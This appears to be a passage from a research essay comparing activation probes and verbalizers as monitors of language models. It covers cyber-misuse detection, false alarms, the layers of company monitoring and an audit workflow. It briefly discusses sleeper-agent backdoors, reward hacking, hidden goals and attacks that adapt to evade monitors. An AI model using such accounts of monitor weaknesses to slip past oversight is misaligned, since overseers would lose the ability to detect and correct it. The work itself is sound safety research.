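A probe learns whatever separates its labels, which may not be what the researcher cares about. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their sleeper-agent detector on a crude substitute, yes and no answers to a generic question, and it still picked out the coding requests, set in 2024, that triggered insecure code. But researchers had planted that behavior deliberately, and Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* leaves open whether the technique would work on a model that had become deceptive naturally.

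Labels can also be correct but too coarse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect both requests for help with cyberattacks and the model's assistance with them in Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. They compared a version trained on labels for whole conversations with one trained on labels for short chunks, each covering a single request, action or explanation.

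Both versions were good at identifying harmful conversations. The one trained on conversation labels scored 0.958 and the one trained on chunk labels scored 0.947, using a form of AUROC that considers only false-positive rates up to 10 percent and gives 0.5 for guessing. But when they had to find the harmful requests within conversations, the scores were 0.641 and 0.900. The version trained on conversation labels had learned to recognize a harmful conversation without learning which part of it was harmful.

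A held-out test exposes this kind of mistake only if its labels are better than the training labels. Researchers who train on a substitute should therefore label at least the test cases for what they want to detect.

Even detailed labels contain errors. A language model labeled the chunks for Beam's probe by working through a series of policy questions. Alfano and colleagues read chunks from harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the language model had labeled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. So the probe's measured error rate includes some of the labeler's mistakes.

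### Knowledge inside the probe

The claim that a probe adds little knowledge of its own fits the small PersonaQA probes, but it is less certain for the probes that companies build.

Beam's probe has about 350,000 parameters and isn't linear. For each token, it reduces a 5,120-number activation to 64 features, uses them to update a running summary of 128 numbers, and converts the summary into a harm score. It was trained on about a million labeled chunks, enough to learn a lot about what cyberattacks look like.

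Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone studying what a model encodes needs to know that the answers come from the activations, so a probe that could answer from its own training needs the same kinds of controls as a verbalizer. A company trying to stop cyberattacks mainly needs the probe's alarms to be correct.

Li and colleagues' main criticism of verbalizers also matters much less for that company. A verbalizer that reconstructs the conversation and infers that the user is planning an attack would be useful even if it recovered nothing the target model had added to the text. Its drawback would be cost, since a model that reads the text directly could do the same job.

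### New questions without retraining

Verbalizers are much more flexible than probes. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training, with tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story or the language of a text. The oracle received a single activation and a yes-or-no question in ordinary words. It generalized to these tasks, while models without oracle training were close to chance. A probe would have needed labeled examples and separate training for each task.

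However, anyone who relies on the oracle's answers needs to know how often they are wrong, and that takes labels. To measure an accuracy of about 90 percent to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, a researcher needs this many cases:

n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 138

That is nearly as many as the 160 people in the PersonaQA probes' training set. Checking a verbalizer on a new question gives researchers about half the labels they need to train and test a probe.

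When labels for a task are available, verbalizers have not outperformed linear probes. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on individual tasks at best matched linear probes. In Sood's audit, probes were better than the natural language autoencoders' readouts at predicting whether social pressure had changed an answer. The probes were trained on exactly that question, but a researcher who knows the target in advance has the same advantage in practice.

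Probes lose this advantage when nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. A probe could test only a reason that someone had already proposed.

Researchers can also combine a probe with a written question. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied "prompted probing", which gives the model a prompt about the monitoring task and then probes its activations. Their summary, *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, reports that this method did better than either asking or probing alone. It needed little labeled data and generalized well, but it takes more compute to run than an ordinary probe because of the extra prompt.

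### When new cases differ from the test set

A measured error rate applies only to data like the test data. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold so that Beam's probe would flag at most 1 percent of harmless conversations in their validation data. At that threshold, the probe caught 92.1 percent of harmful conversations from their synthetic data but only 72.7 percent of those from real deployments, even though more than half of the training conversations came from deployments.

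The false alarm rate varied even more. With a threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms, the probe flagged 0.56 percent of harmless coding sessions in one outside dataset and 19.3 percent of harmless conversations supplied by the security company Gray Swan, although the second estimate has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

These differences matter because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful and the probe catches 94 of them. If it also flags 5.44 percent of the harmless ones, as it did on the main test set, it will raise about 5,400 false alarms, and fewer than 2 in 100 of all its alarms will be correct. At the false alarm rate for the coding sessions, it would raise about 560 false alarms, and about 14 in 100 of all its alarms would be correct.

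Attackers can also adapt. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the share that succeeded unflagged from 8.27 to 0.56 percent, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so couldn't learn to avoid it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues say it is an open question whether a probe would still work on a model that was itself trying to evade monitoring.

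Verbalizers can have the same problems, because they also learn from particular data. Probes have a practical advantage here, since refitting them takes little compute once labels for the new conditions exist.

### Probes in use at AI companies

Companies often deal with false alarms by using a probe as a first filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system with two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats requests that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as attacks. A language model reads the requests in between and decides.

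When the researchers combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Flash about 8 percent of requests, the error rate was lower than with either one alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. These findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used linear probes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the monitored model and added almost no computation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that start with a probe.

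OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own models' behavior. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system. The next layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

These systems look for problems that their developers chose beforehand, so they are good examples of detection with a known target. The usual alternative to them is a language model that reads the text, so they are not evidence that probes are better than verbalizers.

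The probe's advantage over text monitors depends on the task. Beam's probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a language model from Moonshot AI. But the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8 percent compared with 7.2 percent. On whole conversations, the probe detected 94.1 percent of harmful cases and Kimi K3 detected 92.6 percent, with similar false-positive rates. On isolated requests, all three text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates.

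### Computing costs

Li and colleagues estimated the computing time for each part of their work. These are the figures for the PersonaQA comparison with probes:

| Step | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Train the probes | 1 |
| Train the LIT verbalizer on LatentQA | 72 |
| Evaluate LIT once | 9 |
| Evaluate Patchscopes once | 102 |

The figures are lower bounds because they exclude any reruns. They also leave out 8 hours spent teaching the verbalizer about the invented people, which an ordinary audit wouldn't require.

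Patchscopes needs no training when a model is used to interpret its own activations, but searching over 15 source layers and 32 insertion layers for six attributes takes 2,880 runs per evaluation. If someone already knew the best pair of layers, six runs would be enough, taking about 13 minutes in total.

LIT needs its 72 hours of training only once for each target model, so it makes sense to spread them over all the questions people will ask. If the probe's hour divides evenly among the six attributes, the probe takes 0.17 hours per question. LIT's 9 hours cover six attributes at 15 layers, or 0.1 hours per question at a single layer. LIT would then save 0.07 hours per question and need roughly 1,000 questions to make up for its training time.

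That calculation excludes labeling costs because the labels for a known target already exist. If labeling examples for each new question cost as much as ten GPU hours, LIT would become cheaper by the eighth question. Researchers would lose much of this saving if they also labeled cases to check LIT's answers.

For a monitor that runs all the time, the compute needed for each reading matters more than the compute needed for training. A linear probe for a yes-or-no question needs 4,096 multiplications to read one activation from Llama-3.1-8B. A verbalizer the same size as Llama needs about eight billion for every token it processes, about two million times as many.

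Running a probe slows the model's output slightly, because the software has to move activations and wait for scores. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam's probe reduced output speed by 4.8 percent when it shared a GPU with the model and by 0.6 percent when it had its own.

### From a readout to a probe

Auditors can use a verbalizer to find a question and then a probe to test it. Take the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the problem by searching the training data, but an auditor could also have followed these steps:

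1. **Look for recurring themes.** Readouts from many prompts mention Russian before the model has written any Russian.
2. **Write a closed question.** Will the model reply to this English prompt in another language?
3. **Label cases without the verbalizer.** Language-detection software labels each reply, and the auditor matches every prompt that led to a switch with a similar one that didn't.
4. **Train a probe.** It uses activations from the end of each prompt, before the reply begins.
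5. **Test it on new prompts.** The test includes languages that were missing from the training set, and a comparison with a classifier that reads only the prompt's text.

If the probe did better than the text classifier, the auditor would have evidence that the activations provide information beyond the prompt. The auditor would also have a measured error rate for the probe and could use it to flag later conversations with little compute.

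*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar move from discovery to detection. Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They then built probes to detect reward hacking in real time.

The procedure can't start if the verbalizer never mentions the problem, because the auditor then has no hypothesis to test and might conclude that nothing is wrong. An oracle with a blind spot for "leaf" may give the same wrong answer however many times the auditor asks, and a natural language autoencoder may omit a fact that contributes little to reconstruction.

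A judge can also miss information that is in the readout. Sood's language-model judge did well when a sentence in the readout named the influence directly, but it was substantially less accurate when none did. It also often missed a planted word that a simple word count would have found, so auditors should count words as well as use a model to judge the readouts.

Each false claim in a readout can also waste a round of labeling, and an auditor who tests enough of them will eventually find one that seems true. If 20 false hypotheses each have a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Retesting any that pass on fresh cases, with the same 5 percent standard, reduces that risk to about 5 percent.

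The labels must be independent of the readouts. If auditors used the readouts to label cases, the probe would learn to predict the readouts, including their errors. It could then score well on held-out cases without confirming anything about the target model.

Replies in the wrong language are easy to label because anyone can see them. A model that conceals a goal may never reveal it in its behavior, so auditors would have to train other models to have that goal and use their activations as labeled examples. Szablewski and colleagues found that how a model acquires a habit strongly affects how easily oracles detect it. If the same is true of probes, one that works on the auditors' models could fail on the model they suspect without their noticing, because they would have no labeled examples from that model to test it on.
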